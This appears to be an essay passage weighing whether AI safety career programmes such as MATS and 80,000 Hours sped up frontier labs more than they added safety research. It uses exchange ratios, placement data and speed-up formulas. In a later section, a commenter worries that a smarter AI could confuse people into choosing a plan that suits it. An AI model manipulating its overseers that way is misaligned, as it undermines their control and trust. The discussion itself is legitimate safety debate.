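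*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists what each of its 31 authors did. Several had a record of concern about safety. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team and co-written the GPT-2 paper, designed and led the research. Tom Brown, who led the engineering, had earlier worked with Paul Christiano on learning from human feedback. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that language models would keep improving as they were made much larger, and used their research on scaling to guide decisions about the model and its data. Ben Mann worked on the training data and the pretraining experiments. All five later helped found Anthropic, as did another author, Jack Clark.

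Daniel Ziegler, also on the list, is the engineer who joined OpenAI's safety team after six weeks of study, which 80,000 Hours held up as an example in 2018. The paper credits him and six others with building the large-scale models and the infrastructure to train them. He is the clearest documented case of someone who took the recommended route into a safety job and then helped build a frontier model.

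With Ziegler, that makes seven of the 31 authors, or 23%, which is close to the 20% in the illustration. But people who left OpenAI over safety in 2021 didn't necessarily join it for that reason, and career advisers didn't send most of them there. Ziegler asked Amodei, who already worked there, what to study. The seven authors' share reflects how much people worried about AI risk contributed to GPT-3, and the advice probably caused a much smaller part of that contribution.

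The illustration may understate what those seven people did, since it assumes each was only 1.5 times as productive as the average researcher. The people who led the project, directed the engineering and predicted that scale would work must have contributed more than that. It is harder to judge how well others could have replaced them. The same paper calls Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, an early advocate of scaling up such models, and credits Alec Radford with first demonstrating that language models could learn a task from a few examples. Neither left to found Anthropic, so OpenAI would probably have built a very large language model without the seven, but perhaps later.

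Rivals' progress is only weak evidence of how much later GPT-3 would have appeared without the seven. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a larger language model in October 2021, and DeepMind described one that December, about a year and a half after GPT-3. These companies may have been slower than OpenAI would have been without the seven, but they also had GPT-3's results to encourage them. As an illustration, a 10% speed-up over the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would come to about 45 days. If GPT-3 would have appeared a year later without the seven, the speed-up was far greater than 10%.

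Christiano guessed that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while at OpenAI, which provides another rough check. At that rate, ten people like him would have sped it up by a few percent, or very roughly ten days per year. This is less than the 36 days, but it is for the whole field, while the 36 days are for one lab.

The formula gives much smaller results for people who joined training teams later. Two of the MATS alumni who described their jobs in 2024 worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them partly on alignment. Anthropic had about 940 staff at the end of that year. If 61% of them were technical, the share Anthropic's workforce study found for a later date, the two made up about 0.35% of its technical staff. If their output was average, nobody else would have filled their jobs, and a is 0.5, they would have sped the company up by about 0.6 days per year. They may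 have sped it up more, because pretraining teams are a small part of the technical staff and do much of the work that improves the next model.

### A few people can outweigh the rest

The formula uses average output, which hides the effect of exceptional people. Suppose 29 of the 30 recruits in the first illustration are average and one does as much as 30 average researchers. If the lab would not otherwise have filled their jobs, it gains the equivalent of 59 average researchers instead of 30, and the speed-up rises from 0.5% to about 1%, or 3.6 days per year. A survey of fellows' jobs could easily miss the exceptional recruit, and anyone who found her would still need to know what she achieved to estimate her effect.

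The formula doesn't work for people who start organisations. Anthropic's founders may have sped up OpenAI while they worked there and slowed it down when they left. They then created a company that employed 5,300 people by September 2026. To estimate their effect, someone would have to compare the present industry with one without Anthropic, including what Anthropic's staff, investors and chips would have been doing instead.

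### When a lab's gain moves the frontier

Speeding up a lab brings powerful AI closer only if that lab is in the lead or makes the others speed up. If the leader gains two days, the most capable model appears two days earlier, but the same gain at a lab a month behind doesn't change that date.

The early case is more worrying because in 2020 OpenAI was ahead of its rivals in large language models, and its results encouraged them to follow. Its gain probably sped up the whole field by almost as much, and perhaps by more. Today several labs are close together, so an extra third of a day at one of them may not make any advance arrive sooner.

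### AI that does part of the research

AI agents now do much of the work that the formula attributes to people. By August 2026, agents in Anthropic's research groups were working 19 hours for every hour that human staff worked, according to Financial Express. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

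An hour of an agent's work adds much less to research than an hour of a person's. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about four times from staff at Anthropic. If agents' hours counted the same as people's, a lab with 3,000 research staff would have the equivalent of 60,000, and 30 more people would add only 0.05%. But if agents make new recruits and existing staff more productive by the same proportion, 30 recruits still add 1% to the lab's research labour.

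The agents probably change the value of a. Rai reports that since April, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly spending on personnel, excluding share awards. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about once a month, according to Epoch AI. As agents take a larger share of the research budget, salaries take a smaller one, and the argument from spending shares implies that adding 1% more people produces a smaller gain than before.

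AI agents could also make some added staff matter more. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into complementary tasks, so progress on some can't make up for a lack of progress on others. If agents can write code but can't yet judge which experiments are worth running, people with good judgement become the bottleneck. That would make a few experienced researchers more valuable to a lab and most junior ones less valuable. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which might be the real limit.

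If added staff make this year's model slightly better, that model also helps to build the next one slightly sooner. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this feedback loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating AI progress without more staff or chips. They calculated that this would require each one-point gain in model ability, on an index published by Epoch AI, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, which suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

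On those figures, each gain in a lab's methods produces a further gain about 60% as large, and so on, so the total approaches two and a half times the original gain. The third of a day from the first illustration would become most of a day, and the two days would become four or five. If the effect reached 15%, no fixed multiple would apply, and a small early gain could eventually have a large effect. The 9% and the 15% both rest on uncertain data, so the multiple is a guess, but the possibility of compounding is a reason not to dismiss a gain just because it is small.

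### What would turn the estimate into a measurement

The labs could measure *a* directly by randomly giving some teams more researchers or more computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but say it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option they propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but managers make a similar judgement whenever they ask for a larger budget.

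A lab could also publish how many researchers and engineers it employs at each level of seniority, and what shares of its research spending go to people, experiments and AI agents. That would determine L and make the spending-based estimate of a much less crude. None of these figures would identify any employee or reveal a research method.

The most useful figures for n are how many MATS alumni work at each lab and on which teams, which MATS probably already knows. A lab could provide a rough value for q by comparing the average performance rating of its MATS alumni with that of other people it hired at the same time.

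The labs' recruiters have the best evidence on r and p. For each post, they know whether there was a runner-up good enough to hire, how the interviewers scored that person, and whether the lab hired both. They could count how often the lab offered a job to someone else after a candidate turned it down, and how long that took. Outsiders have to rely on much weaker evidence, such as Epoch AI's daily archive of vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI. An advertisement that stays up for months may mean that the lab can't find anyone suitable, or that it is hiring every suitable person it can find.

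## Weighing safety researchers gained against speed added

The advice and fellowships that brought staff to the labs also produced safety researchers, so knowing exactly how much those staff sped up the labs wouldn't show whether the advice did harm overall. Defenders of the programmes often compare the two effects with an exchange ratio, the number of capabilities researchers whose harm they think one safety researcher offsets. At a ratio of 10, a programme that produced one safety researcher and nine capabilities researchers would still do slightly more good than harm. Nobody has measured this ratio, so any figure for it is a judgement.

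### From 5 to 100

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (May 2023), Kidd judged that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety work was worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers do work that hardly matters for AGI, and that safety research had more easy discoveries left.

By 2026 Kidd had apparently raised the figure a great deal. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the post by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the break-even point was probably closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though 10 "isn't crazy". The same comment gave the 8:1 ratio from MATS's career records, so the writer was almost certainly Kidd. He didn't explain the change. Kidd has helped lead MATS since 2022, and a higher break-even point makes its record look better.

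Other guesses fall in between. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, an organiser's comparison of AI safety groups with effective altruist ones, one person put the ratio at perhaps more than 10. Another suggested that a programme should at least not worsen the existing balance, which they estimated at about 20 capabilities researchers per safety researcher.

All of Kidd's figures are for typical capabilities researchers, and a MATS alumna who trains models at a frontier lab isn't typical. If she speeds up the arrival of powerful AI ten times as much as a typical researcher, Kidd's 5 to 10 becomes 0.5 to 1, and his 100 becomes 10. The factor of ten is hypothetical, but Kidd argued that typical researchers do little harm, so adjusting for someone like her must lower his figures.

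### The toy case

The commenter who cited MATS's 2024 survey beneath Bergal's post also gave an example with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of the fellows would go into capabilities.

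This is a lenient test. If MATS had sent 4,000 people into capabilities work along with the 500 in safety, the balance would still have improved to about 9.3:1, even though the capabilities workforce would have grown by 40%. The balance improves whenever a programme sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety, so anyone who uses this test already assumes an exchange ratio of 10.

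The example also depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. If only 2,000 people were directly advancing the frontier, which is the top of the range Mowshowitz gave in 2024, adding 500 would be an increase of 25% rather than 5%. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall only from 2:1 to about 1.7:1. Safety research would still grow by half, but whether that justified the extra labour on frontier models would be a matter of judgement.

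### The break-even point

The comparison is easier to follow with a few symbols:

- S is the number of people the programmes added to safety work.
- C is the number they added to capabilities work.
- k is the exchange ratio.
- e is how much a safety hire also speeds up AI, as a fraction of what a capabilities hire does.

Take the harm done by one added capabilities researcher as one unit. The safety hires then do k × S units of good and e × S units of harm, and the capabilities hires do C units of harm. The flow of people does more good than harm if

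(k − e) × S > C

Dividing both sides by S gives k − e > C / S. With eight safety jobs for each capabilities job, C / S is 0.125, so the flow helps if k − e is above 0.125. Someone who thinks a safety researcher does at least 0.2 units more good than harm should therefore approve of the flow.

The table applies this to placement ratios of 8:1 and 3:1. The 3:1 ratio is the least favourable consistent with MATS's published share of alumni in safety work. In every row, e is 0.5, which means a safety hire speeds up AI half as much as a capabilities hire.

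| k | Net units from 8 safety hires and 1 capabilities hire | Net units from 3 safety hires and 1 capabilities hire |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +795 | +297.5 |
| 5 | +35 | +12.5 |
| 1 | +3 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −5 | −2.5 |

Changing the placement ratio from 8:1 to 3:1 doesn't turn a gain into a loss in any row. The result depends much more on whether safety work does more good than the harm it does by speeding up AI. If it doesn't, a programme that places more people in safety jobs makes things worse, as in the bottom row. The most quoted survey result, 35 alumni in alignment for each one in capabilities, would lower the threshold only to about 0.03. Better placement data would therefore change the minds only of people who think that k − e is small but positive.

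Remmelt Ellen's position is close to the bottom row. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, he argues that a lab can use its safety work to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers and to win over politicians and customers. If a lab's reputation for safety attracts one capabilities researcher for every two safety researchers it employs, that alone adds 0.5 to e. Ellen would rather see less talented people who look untrustworthy join the labs.

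A commenter on Ellen's post took nearly the opposite view, and thought it probably good on balance for worried people to take even capabilities jobs. The commenter argued that someone else would do the work about as well but wouldn't spread concern about AI risk among their colleagues. The commenter also thought that managers could dismiss a warning from the safety team more easily than one from a worried engineer. If this is right, a capabilities hire does less than one unit of harm and may even do good. But if other people could easily fill the capabilities jobs, they might be able to fill the safety jobs too, which would make k smaller.

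### Counting only the people added

S and C include only people who wouldn't otherwise have done that kind of work. Suppose a quarter of the alumni in safety jobs are there because of the programmes, but all the alumni in capabilities jobs are there because of them. The 8:1 ratio then becomes 2:1, and k − e has to be above 0.5.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the growth in safety work to the surge of interest in language models, but argues that the field wouldn't have grown nearly as much without fieldbuilding programmes. Its evidence is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which 60% of respondents said a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient Giving was among their top four career influences. Bergal warns that some of the respondents came to the survey through the programmes. Naming a programme as an influence also doesn't show that it changed the respondent's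 career.

Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that as a student he was fairly sure he would go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he didn't need to be certain about AI safety before trying it, and put him in touch with people doing the work, some of them at labs. He turned down a trading firm, did three internships and joined Anthropic, where he took up interpretability. If he would otherwise have gone into finance, the advice helped produce all of his safety research, along with any speedup in AI that the research caused. Bergal admits that she chose her examples partly because they support her case.

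### What an exchange ratio leaves out about time

The formula for the speed-up gives a rough way to check Kidd's figures. One more capabilities researcher among L makes progress faster by a / L, where a is how strongly progress responds to labour. Over T years she brings powerful AI forward by a × T / L years, and all N safety researchers lose that much time to work. She therefore costs a × N × T / L researcher-years of safety work. A new safety researcher adds T researcher-years over the same period, so

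k = L / (a × N)

In the toy case, with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, k is 20 if a is 0.5 and 100 if a is 0.1. With only 2,000 capabilities researchers and a at 0.5, k is 4. Kidd's range of 5 to 100 is therefore reasonable if all that matters is how many years people spend on safety research.

Measuring safety work in total researcher-years makes the large assumption that ten people can do in one year what one person does in ten. Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey disagreed, because some safety research has to happen in sequence. Governments also need time to pass laws, and more safety researchers at a lab won't make them much faster.

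Acceleration shortens the last stretch before powerful AI, when researchers would have the most capable models to study and there would probably be more researchers to study them. If the safety field were six times larger by then, as it would be after eight years of growth at the rate Kidd estimates, k would be a sixth as large. This would matter less if the labs grew as fast, because each added capabilities researcher would then make less difference.

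New safety researchers may also arrive too late to help. Another commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to outdo human experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. That would roughly halve the average k for new recruits, which would still be well above the break-even point if it started anywhere in Kidd's range. Someone replied that very little of what safety staff achieve comes from their research. This person thought they did more good by helping others understand what is happening with AI, and hoped that recent recruitment wouldn't produce many new lab employees. A different reader asked whether short timelines were a reason to do safety work directly instead of bringing in new people. Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting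 involved, so most of these programmes would still be worthwhile.

### Whether today's methods will keep working

One reply to the toy case disputed how it sorts people into two groups. Current safety research mostly aims to keep today's models doing what their developers want, and the commenter distinguished this from developing methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. If a method makes models easier to sell and improve but fails on those more capable systems, the commenter would in effect count the people who developed it as capabilities researchers.

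To include this in the inequality, let g be the share of safety hires whose work will still help with far more capable systems, and suppose the others do no good. The flow then helps if g × k − e is above C / S. With k at 5, e at 0.5 and the 8:1 ratio, g has to be above 12.5%. With k at 1, it has to be above 62.5%. Someone who thinks most current research will carry over, or that k is high enough, can ignore the objection. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who thinks safety work is only slightly better than useless.

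The commenter also worried that companies might always deploy AI slightly beyond what their safety methods can handle, for example at 110% of the safe level. Better methods would then lead companies to release more powerful products with the same safety shortfall, so even successful research would not reduce the risk. A rule that makes a company wait for better safeguards would prevent this, so weakening such rules also makes safety research less valuable.

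One commenter thought the hardest problem was deciding what people should ask an AI much more capable than themselves to do, since even a moderately smarter system might confuse them into choosing a plan that suits it. The commenter thought MATS focused too much on keeping current models under control to make enough progress on this problem, but wasn't sure that was a mistake. The commenter no longer believed the strongest version of the objection, that most such safety research does more harm than good, but knew people who did.

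### Counting the founding of the labs

Another participant argued that, loosely speaking, efforts to get people working on AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participant wrote that counting this would probably mean such efforts have done far more harm than good so far, but that it wasn't clear whether to count it.

The claim rests partly on financial ties. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists early investments in DeepMind by Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It also lists investments in Anthropic by Tallinn and Moskovitz, and $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried. But an investment doesn't show that a company would have failed without it. People also disagree about which early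 supporters were effective altruists, since some were warning about AI before the movement existed.

The founding of the labs would add a large harm, F, to the right-hand side of the inequality. If F were 10,000 units, the movement would have needed more than 2,200 additional safety researchers to make up for it if k − e were 4.5, or about 100 if k − e were 99.5. Habryka's demand that the movement's benefits be counted as broadly would add a term on the left as well. He included among the benefits a public record of having worried about AI for a long time, for altruistic reasons. He thought the benefits might outweigh the acceleration from all three labs, but still found it "pretty plausible" that the movement had done much more harm than good. Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of either term.

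Bergal was unpersuaded by the objection for similar reasons. She doubted that slower AI development would have given society much more useful time to prepare, because without the movement people would have faced the risks "more blindly". She also thought future acceleration would probably be much smaller than any in the past, since so much money and interest now come from people who aren't particularly worried about catastrophe. She funds these programmes and so has a stake in the answer, but the speed-up estimates for large and small labs support her on this last point.

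Her reply is more convincing for ordinary hires than for founders. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended MATS in early 2023, told Bergal that Apollo Research, which he later founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But an alumnus who started another frontier lab could speed up AI more than all the alumni who took capabilities jobs at existing labs.
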